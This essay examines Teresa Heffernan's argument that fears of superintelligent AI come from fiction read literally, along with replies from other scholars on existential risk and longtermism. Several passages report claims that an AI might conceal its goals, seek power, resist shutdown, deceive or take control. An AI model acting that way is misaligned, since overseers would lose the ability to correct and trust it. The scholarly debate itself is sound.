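# Teresa Heffernan's critique of superintelligence and existential-risk narratives as fiction

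## Heffernan's work and the predictions she disputes

Teresa Heffernan is a professor of English at Saint Mary's University in Halifax, Nova Scotia. She studies how fiction has shaped artificial intelligence and robotics, and she criticises the belief that machines will surpass human intelligence and then either rescue humanity or wipe it out. That belief is about as old as AI research. Alan Turing, the British mathematician and a founder of computer science, wrote in 1951 that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. For decades, mainly futurists and a few philosophers developed the idea. By 2023, the heads of leading AI companies were publicly warning of human extinction, and politicians were inviting them to discuss it.

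Many AI researchers regard that danger as a technical problem that needs solving before the machines get much stronger. Their opponents think talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI does now through biased decisions, surveillance, exploited labour and heavy use of energy and water. Heffernan sides with the opponents, but she came to that position in an unusual way, as a literary scholar who thinks engineers have misread novels and films.

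### From apocalyptic novels to robot laboratories

Heffernan's early work had little to do with computers. Her first book, *Post-Apocalyptic Culture* (2008), is about twentieth-century novelists who no longer trusted that history was heading towards a meaningful end. In an interview for *In the Spotlight*, a series from the Centre for Apocalyptic and Post-Apocalyptic Studies (CAPAS) at Heidelberg University, she said that traditional stories of apocalypse held out hope of a better world after the destruction. She wanted to know why, since the 1950s, the word has increasingly come to mean catastrophe alone. Her second book, *Veiled Figures* (2016), starts from the original meaning of "apocalypse", which is "unveiling", and follows three centuries of Western and Eastern argument over veiled women.

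Heffernan saw talk about AI as a return to an older, more hopeful kind of apocalyptic story. In the summary of her Heidelberg research project, *Artificial Intelligence and the (Post)Apocalyptic Imaginary*, she describes "prophets of AI" who announce the birth of a superintelligence that will destroy the world, renew it, or both.

Heffernan told CAPAS that she began to follow such claims around the early 2000s. *Teresa Heffernan*, a June 2022 profile from Saint Mary's University, gives a later date, 2010, when she noticed while reading scientific journals that people "kept referencing fiction like it was prophetic". Both dates may be right, if a passing interest turned into a research topic. She then visited laboratories in Japan, Europe and America, interviewed people in the field, stayed at a hotel staffed by robots, and spent time with a geminoid, a robot that looks like its owner. She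 told CAPAS that she returned "more than a little skeptical". She told her university that when people in the field talked of technology becoming more human or more intelligent, they meant more storage and data, faster computing and more sophisticated algorithms, which in her view have little to do with human intelligence.

These visits are the nearest thing to fieldwork behind her critique. They led to a workshop she organised at Saint Mary's, where the novelist Vikram Chandra spoke on 1 April 2017 about the pleasures of ambiguity. So she formed her doubts from the robots of the 2000s and 2010s, before the large language models that have driven the debate since 2022. But her case against the predictions rests on how the people making them use stories, not on what she saw in the laboratories.

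### The writings on AI

The workshop's scholars came from fields that rarely work together, and the book that followed, *Cyborg Futures* (Heffernan, 2019), has contributors from evolutionary biology, literary theory, robotics, anthropology, sociology and environmental studies, among others. Before it came out, Heffernan had published two short pieces on the theme. In *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* (Heffernan, 2018), an article on Steven Spielberg's 2001 film about a robot boy who wants to be real, she likened the roboticists who advised on the film to the boy, who takes the story of Pinocchio literally. In *Why Technoscience Needs Fiction*, a short essay for her publisher, apparently from the same year, she objects to executives who announce that *Star Trek* is coming true. Robots and talking computers in fiction, she writes, are no more real than talking lions or witches. She does grant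 in the same essay that machine learning and robotics "have lots to offer".

Her introduction to *Cyborg Futures* contains much of the later argument in brief. She lists several myths that she thinks distort the field. One is the framing of policy with fiction. Her example is a 2015 draft report for the European Parliament on robotics, which opens with Frankenstein's monster, Pygmalion, the Golem of Prague and Karel Čapek's robots before discussing real robots. Another is the treatment of animals and machines as interchangeable, which she traces to Descartes. She also rejects the presentation of AI as autonomous, because people produce the books, music, images and translations from which the machines get their "knowledge". Heffernan also wrote a later chapter of the volume on *Ex Machina*, Alex Garland's film about a programmer who tests a humanlike robot, and on how literally the robotics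 industry takes such stories.

Heffernan's paper "The Imitation Game, the 'Child Machine,' and the Fathers of AI", which appeared online in *AI & Society* in June 2022, traces several of the field's assumptions to Turing's 1950 article. She was due in Heidelberg that autumn for her fellowship. Her project there gave more weight to the physical side of AI. She wanted to restore "the materiality/reality of machines", meaning things like conflict minerals, the water servers need, and electronic waste.

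Her fullest statement, *Orga is not Mecha* (Heffernan, 2023), followed in *Apocalyptica*, a journal from Heidelberg's university press. The title comes from the Spielberg film, in which "mecha" are manufactured beings and "orga" are living ones. The issue is dated 2023, but the text mentions the closing of an Oxford institute in April 2024, so she must have finished it after the issue's date. She has also turned the argument into a keynote lecture, "Mecha is not Orga", announced in StFX's *DHSI East Keynote Lecture*.

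In March 2024, when Heffernan was a fellow at the University of Toronto's Jackman Humanities Institute, she was still writing a book called *Where AI Meets Fiction*, according to an interview in *JHI Circle of Fellows Spotlight* (Johnston, 2024). Its working title at Heidelberg had been *Where Science Meets Fiction: AI and the Ethical Imagination*. As of December 2026, the book does not seem to have appeared under either title. In the interview, she said her research aims to revive "a productive tension between science and fiction". She wants fiction to be more than advertising for technology companies, and science to be more than the appearance of science.

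### Five terms

The dispute has a vocabulary of its own, and some of its words do not mean quite what they seem to.

*Superintelligence* is a hypothetical AI that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it excels only at chess. A machine that equals people in every field, which the industry calls artificial general intelligence (AGI), does not qualify either.

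The *singularity* is a predicted moment when machine intelligence improves so fast that human life changes in ways no one can forecast. In the introduction to *Cyborg Futures*, Heffernan describes it as "the merging of man and machine". Her description is closer to Ray Kurzweil's well-known version than to the general idea, which leaves open whether people merge with the machines, live beside them or disappear.

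An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. A world dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow would count, but a plague that killed a billion people would not if the survivors could rebuild.

*Transhumanism* is the movement to use technology to overcome human biological limits, including ageing and death. Heffernan's 2019 description also includes belief in the inevitability of general AI, in an autonomous superintelligence, in the singularity and in immortality. Many transhumanists hold all of these beliefs, but a person can hold some without the others. Someone who wants a cure for ageing may think superintelligence is nonsense, and someone who fears superintelligence may have no wish to live for ever. Heffernan treats the fear of AI largely as an outgrowth of transhumanism, which fits some of the people she discusses better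 than others.

*Longtermism* is the view that positively influencing the far future is a key moral priority, or in its strong form the overriding one. It bears on existential risk because, if the future could hold vastly more people than are alive today, even a small reduction in the chance of extinction may appear to outweigh almost any good we could do now. But people can worry about extinction without accepting longtermism, because an extinction in the next few decades would kill everyone now alive. Heffernan criticizes transhumanism in *Orga is not Mecha*, while the detailed criticism of longtermism comes from others.

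### Kurzweil, Bostrom and Musk

Heffernan names many believers in superintelligence. Three of them show how much their claims differ.

Ray Kurzweil is an American inventor and a co-founder of Singularity University, which, as Heffernan points out, is a company that sells seminars, not a university. In *The Singularity Is Near: When Humans Transcend Biology* (2005), he forecast that machines would match human intelligence by 2029 and that the singularity, "a profound and disruptive transformation in human capability", would occur in 2045. He expects people to become far more intelligent by merging with their machines.

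Nick Bostrom, a Swedish-born philosopher, founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), he warns that if people build a machine far more capable than themselves before they know how to control its goals, it may gain the power to shape a future that has no place for them. He wrote that humans facing this prospect are "like small children playing with a bomb", but he did not say when it might happen.

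Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, has issued his warnings mostly in talks and online posts. In 2014 he told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that AI was probably the biggest existential threat and that with it "we are summoning the demon". The same year he wrote on Twitter that AI was potentially "more dangerous than nukes". In 2023 he founded his own AI company and signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems.

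Kurzweil's claim is mainly a promise with dates, so events can prove it wrong. Bostrom argues that if certain conditions hold, certain outcomes will probably follow, so a critic has to attack a step in his reasoning. Musk's remarks give a verdict with very little reasoning. Heffernan treats all such talk as one story that can end in salvation or doom. She has good reason to, since the same people often promise the one and warn of the other. In *Cyborg Futures* she calls it a case of "the foxes guarding the chicken coop" when transhumanists who long for superintelligence sit on the boards that are meant to keep it safe. But a flaw in Kurzweil's timetable doesn't refute Bostrom's argument, so a critic who treats them together has to check that each objection applies to the claim it is meant to answer.

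### The statement of May 2023

*Orga is not Mecha* responds to a public warning by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research underlies modern AI, and Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, who head OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The New York Review of Books printed the one-sentence warning in full: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..."

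Heffernan describes this as a warning that a superintelligent AI "might evolve, outsmart humans, and turn against us". The signatories name AI as a source of extinction risk, but they don't specify how it would cause extinction or use the word "superintelligence". Someone could sign because they fear rebellious machines, or because they fear a terrorist might use AI to design a virus.

The rogue-machine scenario that Heffernan disputes does appear in the Center's own statements. She quotes its director, Dan Hendrycks, who told CBC News that an AI might conceal goals that differ from human ones, and she quotes its website on AIs that seek power, resist shutdown and deceive. Both passages are about loss of control, which many of the signatories clearly had in mind. The website also listed other dangers, including malicious use by people and a reckless race between companies or armies. Heffernan's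 paper addresses only loss of control, the danger on the list that most resembles a film plot. If she is right that the fear of a machine with its own goals comes from fiction, that fear loses support, but her argument does not weaken the case for worrying about a man-made plague.

Heffernan argues that the superintelligent machine that saves or destroys humanity comes from novels and films, which the AI industry has read literally and offers in place of scientific evidence. She interprets the fear of those who sincerely believe in the threat as displacement, an unconscious defence in which they fear an imaginary culprit instead of facing the damage their own industry does to society and the planet.

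## Her argument that superintelligence is fiction read literally

In *Orga is not Mecha*, Heffernan describes fiction as open and figurative. Novelists don't claim to report facts, and readers can interpret a talking machine in several ways without believing in it. The problem arises when readers take the machine literally, as a forecast or a blueprint, and the story becomes a myth. She takes this term from the literary critic Frank Kermode, who defined myth as "a fiction not consciously held to be fictive" and thought it dangerous for that reason.

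Heffernan thinks elites have often spread myths in their own interest since Plato described the "noble lie" in the *Republic*. In Plato's example, the founders of an ideal city tell its people that a god mixed gold, silver or baser metals into their souls, so that everyone will accept their rank. She places the AI industry in this tradition because its leaders cite stories where a scientist would cite evidence.

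Kermode's idea of myth and Plato's noble lie are less compatible than she suggests. Whoever makes up a noble lie knows it is false, whereas people who live by a myth in Kermode's sense believe it. Heffernan uses both ideas, since she allows for cynics in the industry as well as true believers, but the two charges need different evidence. Showing that an executive is lying requires evidence of what he privately thinks, while showing that a researcher has mistaken a story for a fact requires evidence that the story is his reason for believing it.

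Heffernan uses climate science as her model of real evidence. For decades, she writes, climate scientists have collected observations, run reproducible tests of their hypotheses, and traced extreme weather and species loss to industries that run on petroleum. Governments and companies have resisted or delayed acting on this work, while investors have put billions into what she calls "fiction-fueled dreams" of sentient robots and downloaded brains.

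### Butler's joke and Turing's forecast

Heffernan's first case is *Erewhon* (1872), Samuel Butler's satirical novel about a country whose people come to fear that machines are evolving and will take over. They destroy every invention of the previous 271 years. They spend several years arguing over a mangle, a device with rollers that washerwomen used to wring and press clothes, before ruling that it too is dangerous. For Heffernan, the mangle shows that Butler is joking.

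Heffernan argues that Turing read Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* too literally. He listed it in the bibliography of his 1950 article on machine intelligence. In "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory" (1951), he wrote that we should expect machines to take control "in the way that is mentioned in Samuel Butler's 'Erewhon'". Heffernan describes him as known for being overly literal, citing his biographer Andrew Hodges. She concludes that the source of his speculations was "fiction not science".

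She is right that Butler was joking, but slightly wrong about his target. She quotes his phrase "specious misuse of analogy" and takes it to mean that he was deliberately misapplying Darwin's theory to machines. In the *Preface to Second Edition*, which Standard Ebooks reprints, Butler denies that he was laughing at Darwin. He says he is surprised that no reviewer has thought of the book at which such a misuse of analogy "would seem most naturally levelled", but he declines to name it. He had already told Darwin, in a letter of 11 May 1872, that he had been thinking of "Butler's analogy", which is *The Analogy of Religion* (1736), a defence of Christianity by the theologian Joseph Butler.

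Samuel Butler was mocking a way of arguing about religion, and he used machines as his example. His letter to Darwin still helps Heffernan, because he calls the theory that machines will supplant humanity "obviously absurd" and says he first developed it "for mere fun". But she draws the lesson that nobody should take literary figures literally, while Butler's lesson was that people can make an absurd conclusion sound plausible with a little ingenuity. A reader who applied his lesson to Turing would look for the faulty step in Turing's reasoning.

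Butler took some of the ideas in those chapters seriously. In his 1901 preface to *Erewhon*, he recalled that a second newspaper article, which treated machines from a different point of view, became several pages of the novel and led him to a theory he believed to be "quite sound". That theory, which he published in *Life and Habit*, is about heredity in living things, so it does not show that he foresaw superintelligence.

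Turing gives reasons for his prediction before he mentions Butler's *Erewhon*. Once machines could think, he wrote, they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. "At some stage therefore" they would take control. The "therefore" refers to these claims about the machines, and he uses the novel to illustrate the result, much as someone might call a police state Orwellian. The argument doesn't depend on the novel. It isn't very good, though, because Turing doesn't explain how machines that out-think people would come to control them, or why they would want to.

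In *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, the computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019) quotes another of Turing's warnings from 1951, in which Turing imagined people keeping the machines subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments" but still feeling greatly humbled. Turing mentions no novel in the passage Wilks quotes.

### Good's intelligence explosion

Irving John Good, a mathematician who had worked with Turing at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, gave the idea the form that people still argue about. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and the resulting "intelligence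 explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Heffernan quotes Good's next remarks, that it is curious how seldom people make this point outside science fiction, and that it is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously. She reads this as a scientist relying on stories. But Good has already finished his argument by then, and the works he cites for the remark include two earlier pieces of his own, from 1951 and 1959. Immediately afterwards, he does use a story as an objection, in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. He replies that the machine could gradually improve itself by acquiring new equipment.

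*Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959) is a better test, because Good wrote it before the remark about science fiction. It is a lecture he gave at IBM in December 1958. Much of it is about nerve cells and the perceptron, Frank Rosenblatt's early attempt at a machine that learns to recognise patterns. Good also considers how a machine might reward itself for finding a better way to classify its experiences. In a later passage, which cites no fiction, he says that a good enough machine "can be put to work designing an even better machine", and calls the result an explosion. He says that whether it leads to utopia or to the extermination of the human race will depend on how the machines handle the problem.

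Good may still have met the idea in stories first, as his 1966 remark suggests, and a choice between utopia and extermination sounds much like the tale Heffernan describes. But she charges that fiction stands in for proof, and in Good's case it doesn't. Stories gave him an illustration and an objection to answer.

None of this makes Good's argument science in the sense that Heffernan admires in climate research. He had no measurements of any such machine. He called his paper speculative and said he offered no apology for that. His argument also doesn't establish that, once a machine can design a better machine than people can, each further improvement will be as easy as the last. If improvements get harder, progress may stop after a few steps. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not arrive in the twentieth century, and it didn't. His guesses about its design have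 held up better. He expected a very large artificial neural network, skilled with language and trained by people partly through positive and negative reinforcement.

Heffernan sorts claims about AI into science and fiction, but Good's paper is an argument with premises that a critic can dispute, so it fits neither category. She comes closest to disputing them when she complains that the industry prizes speed, calculation and games with a winner, and treats this limited kind of intelligence as the only kind. If she is right, a machine might beat everyone at chess and mathematics and still fall short of Good's definition, which covers every intellectual activity. She doesn't ask whether such a machine could still be good enough at designing machines to start the explosion.

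### HAL and the third culture

Good and Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, both advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), in which a spaceship's computer, HAL 9000, turns on its crew. Heffernan thinks Kubrick believed what the scientists told him. She quotes him saying that the world would soon contain "machine entities" with at least as much intelligence as people and the same potential for emotion. The film then influenced scientists in turn. Fifty years after it came out, David Stork gave a talk on whether anyone could now design a computer to match HAL. Heffernan sees a circle in which scientists inspired by fiction help to make more fiction, which inspires more scientists.

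Heffernan doesn't blame the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* itself, which she finds poetic and deeply ambiguous and which Kubrick refused to explain. She is more critical of the studio's publicity, which promised that everything in the film could happen within three decades, and of the novel Arthur C. Clarke wrote alongside the script, which spells out what Kubrick left open.

In *Advising Stanley Kubrick on 2001*, which Web of Stories recorded in 2011, Minsky said Kubrick had asked him whether computers would speak coherently by 2001. Minsky answered that their voices would be very good but that he doubted they would understand very well what they were saying. If he remembered the conversation correctly after more than forty years, he did not promise Kubrick a HAL by 2001, although according to Heffernan he was also predicting superintelligent machines in the 1960s.

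There is also some doubt about how much HAL frightened AI researchers. In Sloan Science & Film's *The Spark*, one of Bostrom's colleagues at Oxford said that most science fiction had projected standard fears onto machines without taking the machines seriously in their own right. Heffernan would probably agree. But he also said that AI researchers had done little work on safety, because they mostly thought their own machines were too dumb to come up with a clever plan. If so, decades of films about murderous computers had not persuaded them that they had a safety problem.

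By the time Kubrick was working on *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* in the 1980s, the AI industry had failed to deliver on its promises and was losing support. He again consulted researchers, including Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. Kubrick had read Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988), which describes human minds moving into self-improving robots and outlasting all biological life. Heffernan objects that the book depends on "highly questionable premises", such as that electronic parts can replace neurons and that consciousness is a computation that someone could download. Here she does dispute the premises, although she doesn't argue against them at length.

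She also examines how such ideas found an audience. Moravec belonged to the circle around John Brockman, a literary agent who ran the Edge Foundation. In 1959 the novelist and scientist C. P. Snow had complained of a gulf between scientists and literary intellectuals and hoped the two would start talking. Brockman borrowed Snow's phrase "third culture" but, according to Heffernan, gave up Snow's hope of dialogue. In Brockman's version, scientists and technology executives would replace the literary intellectuals and take their ideas straight to the public without peer review. She quotes Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine, who wrote that science pursues truth while "nerd culture" pursues novelty. This history helps to explain how the story spread. It does less to explain where the story came from, since a bold prediction that owed nothing to fiction could have reached the public by the same route.

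### Reading robots as figures

Heffernan wants people to keep reading about robots, but to read as she reads *A.I.*, the film Steven Spielberg finished after Kubrick's death. It is set after rising seas have flooded the world's coastal cities. Professor Hobby, who has lost his son, runs a company that builds David, a robot child that will love its owner for ever. While her own son lies frozen in a tank, a woman called Monica takes David in and reads him *Pinocchio*, but she later abandons him in the woods. David sets off to find the Blue Fairy, who turned Pinocchio into a real boy. Monica has told him that stories are not real, but he insists that they are. He prays to a statue of the fairy at a submerged theme park until the sea freezes over. Two thousand years later, advanced robots dig him out, and the statue shatters when he goes up to it.

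Heffernan extends her earlier comparison of David with the film's advisers to the whole AI industry, which she thinks confuses fact and fiction as David does. Hobby is the businessman who profits from the confusion. Kubrick's plans for the film support her to some extent. He insisted on calling it a fairy tale, wanted to name it *Pinocchio*, and instantly rejected a treatment by Clarke. Heffernan wonders whether Kubrick had lost faith in the scientists' claims since *2001*, but she doesn't answer the question.

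She also suggests a second reading, in which the robots burned before jeering crowds at a "Flesh Fair" stand for an underclass of poor and hunted people. A viewer can accept both readings, which is what she means by calling fiction open. But no reading of the film can settle whether a machine could think or feel. Heffernan writes that "we know David does not feel", and she points to his exposed circuits and his unblinking eyes at the bottom of a swimming pool. Those are a director's choices, and another director could film a robot that does feel. The flooded New York is also a director's choice, and she takes it seriously because climate scientists have found independently that the seas are rising. It is sensible to rely on evidence from outside the film, and the same test ought to apply to the machines, because the film can neither supply good reasons to expect them nor weaken any that exist.

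Her other model is *R.U.R.*, Karel Čapek's play from the early 1920s, which introduced the word "robot". Heffernan explains in *Why Technoscience Needs Fiction* that Čapek took it from a Slavic word for forced labour. She reads the play as being about factories, though a literal reader will see a warning about robots, since they kill human beings. Young Rossum, an engineer, wants the cheapest possible labour, so he designs a worker by leaving out everything in a human being that work does not require. Harry Domin, the factory's director, believes that "any acceleration constitutes progress" and promises an end to poverty and toil, but what follows is unemployment, great wealth for a few owners, and robot armies. In *Orga is not Mecha*, Heffernan compares Domin with Sam Altman, who wrote in 2023 that artificial general intelligence could help by "increasing abundance". The comparison does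 not depend on whether anyone could build Čapek's robots.

### Prophets, destruction and renewal

Heffernan's Heidelberg project includes the idea that AI has its prophets of destruction and renewal. She doesn't develop this idea in *Orga is not Mecha*, but others have worked it out in more detail.

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, calls the movement "Apocalyptic AI". Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, summarise his account in four parts. Believers divide the universe into mind and body, or software and hardware. They feel alienated from the world because human minds learn slowly and human bodies die. They look forward to a glorious new world of computation and expect to get there by uploading their minds into machines. Geraci argues that Moravec and Kurzweil borrowed this structure from Jewish and Christian texts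 such as the Book of Revelation.

His account partly conflicts with Heffernan's, because if the hope of a machine paradise goes back to scripture, science fiction may have passed it on without being its source. The four parts also fit Moravec and Kurzweil much better than the people who signed the warning of May 2023, which contains no promise of new bodies or a new world.

In *The AI Apocalypse*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council, Thelot (2026) also considers the pessimists. Thelot finds six stages in predictions of the end: a corrupt world, a prophecy, a time of trials, a threat to humanity's survival, a rescue and a utopia. In the AI version, human bodies are frail and technologists promise to free us from them. People then lose their jobs, a superintelligence threatens everyone, researchers find a way to give it human values, and an age of abundance begins. Thelot infers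 that the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties".

That doesn't follow. Thelot's own example of a rescue without a god is scientists who divert an asteroid at the last second. A warning about a real asteroid would fit most of the same stages, and people would be right to listen to it. Many climate warnings would fit them too, and Heffernan rightly treats those as science. Thelot makes a stronger point by citing a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predictions that the end was near, which is a good reason to ask for evidence when someone makes another.

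### Other readers, and what fiction is for

Heffernan separates fiction from fact more strictly than many scholars of AI stories. Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal (2019) surveyed 300 narratives about AI, some fictional and some not, and sorted the hopes and fears in them into four categories. Heffernan objects that such broad categories lose the history and culture behind each story, and that a survey which mixes novels with non-fiction ignores the difference between them. Her second objection depends on how people use the survey. They can reasonably count novels and newspapers together to learn what the public fears, because readers pick up fears from both, but not to learn which fears are justified.

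Heffernan makes a related complaint about Seo-Young Chu, a theorist of science fiction whose chapter on robot rights assumes that people will one day share the earth with sentient robots. Isabella Hermann, who also writes about *Ex Machina* and *A.I.*, takes a similar view to Heffernan's. She warns that science communicators can cause problems when they use the stock devices of science fiction to explain AI. Her warning would apply to the AI industry's critics as much as to its promoters.

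The historian Jill Lepore reached a similar view through politics. *Jill Lepore on why Silicon Valley gets science fiction wrong* (Kane, 2026) is an interview about her book *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State*, which describes a world in which machines owned by corporations govern people who never agreed to it. Lepore argues that the people building this world read a lot of science fiction but read it badly, because in the stories such a state is "nearly always a nightmare". She also calls some of the stories "terrifyingly prescient". Her favourite is E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909), in which a woman lives in a cell where a Machine provides everything, until it breaks down and everybody dies. Heffernan, who dislikes it when people treat fiction as prophecy, might well object to "prescient". If Forster could see something true about our dependence on machines, another novelist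 may have seen something true about their power.

Heffernan would probably reply that fiction isn't meant to predict the future. In *Why Technoscience Needs Fiction*, she writes that literature has always explored what it means to be human, who counts as human, and what sort of world we want to live in. She quotes the novelist Ursula K. Le Guin on the need for people who can imagine "alternatives to how we live now". She also cites Percy Bysshe Shelley, who argued in 1821 that people had extended their power over nature without cultivating their imagination to match, and so had remained slaves themselves. Her example of the opposite approach is SciFutures, a firm that hires fiction writers to promote "preferred" futures for clients such as Ford, Visa and Colgate. She objects to Singularity University for the same reason, pointing out that it sets out to solve humanity's hardest problems but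 offers no courses in literature, history or philosophy.

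## Whether talk of extinction hides present harms, and the wider critique of longtermism

Heffernan thinks the story of the rogue machine is both false and harmful. In *Orga is not Mecha*, she argues that it distracts people from real damage, serves the industry's interests, and lets sincere believers unknowingly avoid their own guilt.

One of these charges can be true when another is false. An honest warning may still distract people, and a company may profit from a true warning. The charge about guilt concerns what goes on in a believer's mind, so it could be right even if the public ignored the warnings.

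The harms Heffernan has in mind include the concentration of wealth and power, breach of copyright, biased data, surveillance, deepfakes, disinformation and "ghost work", the hidden human labour behind automated systems. In her Heidelberg project summary, she adds machines built to become obsolete, the theft of data, the erosion of democratic institutions and the "uberisation of work". She also claims there that the idea of AI as an existential risk has both contributed to environmental devastation and distracted people from it. She takes the distraction charge from other critics, among whom it was already common in 2023, but the diagnosis of displacement seems to be her own.

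### From the Extropy Institute to Oxford

Heffernan traces the study of existential risk back to the extropians, a mostly male circle of technology enthusiasts who took new names, had secret handshakes and hoped to live forever. In 1994 their Extropy Institute had only about 300 members. Bostrom broke with them in 1998 and founded the World Transhumanist Association to win transhumanism academic respect. In 2005, she writes, he "rebranded himself" as a theorist of existential risk. The futurist James Martin, Musk and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz all helped fund his Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. The Future of Life Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, two similar bodies, opened soon after. She names Musk and the investor Peter Thiel among their donors. Singularity University opened in 2009 with backing from Google.

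Heffernan cites no source for her account of the funding, which is mostly right but needs some corrections. The Future of Life Institute is an independent non-profit. She places it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where its co-founder Max Tegmark teaches. Musk did give it $10 million in 2015. Thiel's best-known gifts in this field went to a different organisation, the Singularity Institute in California. Moskovitz's foundation gave the Oxford institute far more than Musk did. Heffernan leaves out Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped to build Skype and who co-founded and helped to fund both the Cambridge centre and the Future of Life Institute.

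"Rebranded" is also unfair to Bostrom. *Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025), a hostile survey of speculation about AI, dates his essay on existential risks to 2002, three years before the Oxford institute opened.

Her main point still holds. A few people who got rich from technology paid for much of this work, which would probably have stayed obscure without them. She is less convincing in saying that the institutes lent academic legitimacy to transhumanism. The Cambridge centre also studies pandemics and climate change, and researchers can work on either without supporting transhumanism.

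### Who gains from the warnings

Heffernan says that myths serve a ruling elite, but she doesn't explain in much detail how a company profits by announcing that its product might kill everyone. O’Sullivan offers an explanation in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025). He works in a similar field to Heffernan, teaching English and digital humanities at University College Cork. He argues that executives who warn of catastrophe make themselves look indispensable, as the only people responsible enough to build the machine safely. That role requires enormous investment and little outside control. Grba adds that the large companies have argued for licensing only developers with strong internal safeguards, which would limit licenses to those same companies.

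This is plausible as an account of some executives, but less so as an account of the whole movement. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the argument into premises and questions the causal step in each. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT, rather than talk of extinction, brought in the investment, and that the faster development that followed made more people worry about extinction.

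California's bill SB 1047 is a harder case for critics who see talk of extinction as simply a tool of the AI industry, because that talk led to a bill that OpenAI opposed. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) report in *AI going rogue?* that the Center for AI Safety helped to draft the bill. The Center had published the extinction statement of May 2023, which OpenAI's chief executive signed. The bill proposed an oversight board, compulsory safety tests and legal liability for AI companies. The governor vetoed it in 2024.

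Bareis and colleagues credit Thiel and the investor Marc Andreessen with helping to bring the existential-risk agenda into American policymaking, but Andreessen has argued nearly the reverse, that excessive caution is the real threat. The mathematician Olle Häggström counts him among the "accelerationists", who want AI companies left free to race ahead. Having influence and strong views on AI does not make Thiel and Andreessen allies of the people who want it slowed down.

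### Eugenics, labour and literature

The best-known critique of the movement comes from the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, who coined the label TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out by evidence and calculation how to do the most good. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Gebru and Torres argue that the drive to build artificial general intelligence is rooted in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They say that eugenicist attitudes to race, class and disability persist in the movement, and that its language of "safety" helps it evade accountability. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks, because nobody can design safety tests for a machine meant to do everything.

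Heffernan has the same opponents but gives a different history of them, one that starts from novels and a philosophy of nature and does not involve eugenics. She quotes Immanuel Kant on reason revealing in us "a superiority over nature" and argues that industries have since treated nature as a dead thing to exploit. In her view, people who think of life as a machine will naturally imagine that a machine could come alive, and will also find it easier to wreck the living world.

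Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, gives fiction a smaller role. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, writes that technologists exploit their audience's familiarity with science fiction when they talk about thinking machines. The stories help to sell the product, whether or not the seller believes them. *The AI Con* (2025), which she wrote with the sociologist Alex Hanna, contains the sentence "AI is always people". Her article supports this with an estimate that data work makes up about 80 per cent of the effort in a machine-learning product, and with the example of a supposedly automatic shop checkout that depended on workers in India. Bender also calls chatbots a "parlor trick", but the argument about labour doesn't depend on that claim, because a system that can do difficult work may still rely on badly paid people.

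O'Sullivan mentions HAL and Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, but he traces the idea of superintelligence to Cold War strategy at the RAND Corporation, where analysts worked out how a nuclear war might go. Unlike Heffernan, he accepts that abstract reasoning about superintelligence clarified questions that later proved useful for policy. He also offers alternatives, including Indigenous organisations that govern their communities' data and unions that bargain over the software used to manage their members.

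Grba comes closest to Heffernan in his suspicion of science fiction, but he blames the books as well as their readers. He calls the prose of many famous science-fiction writers turgid and kitschy, and thinks the genre can narrow the imagination by making certain ideas seem settled. Heffernan would probably disagree, since she wants engineers to read more fiction and read it better.

### The longtermists' own case

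Longtermists believe that a person's life matters equally whenever it happens, so they give great weight to the huge number of people who may live in the future. The strong version of the view uses expected value, which is an outcome's value multiplied by its probability. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom assumed that the future could hold at least 10^16 lives. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point, or 10^-8, would then be worth 10^8 (a hundred million) lives.

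Bareis and colleagues misstate the view when they say that longtermists consider future people more valuable than living ones. The longtermist argument requires only that future people count equally and that there are a great many of them. Grba makes the better objection that expected value is hard to calculate when nobody knows the probabilities. A philanthropist who can't tell whether a project lowers the risk by 10^-8 or raises it by the same amount learns nothing from calculating its expected value. Grba also objects to Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which includes a permanent failure to reach technological maturity. Under that definition, a fair and sustainable society that many people would be glad to live in would count as a catastrophe if it gave up on major new technology.

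Heffernan makes none of these objections in her 2023 paper. She attacks the transhumanist wish to escape the body and master nature. A longtermist could share her disgust at that wish and want above all to protect the climate for people not yet born.

In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) still accepts the longtermist argument but has lost his enthusiasm for using it in public. He thinks that AI could kill people alive today within years, and that talk of distant generations makes the danger sound less urgent than it is.

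### Replies to the TESCREAL thesis

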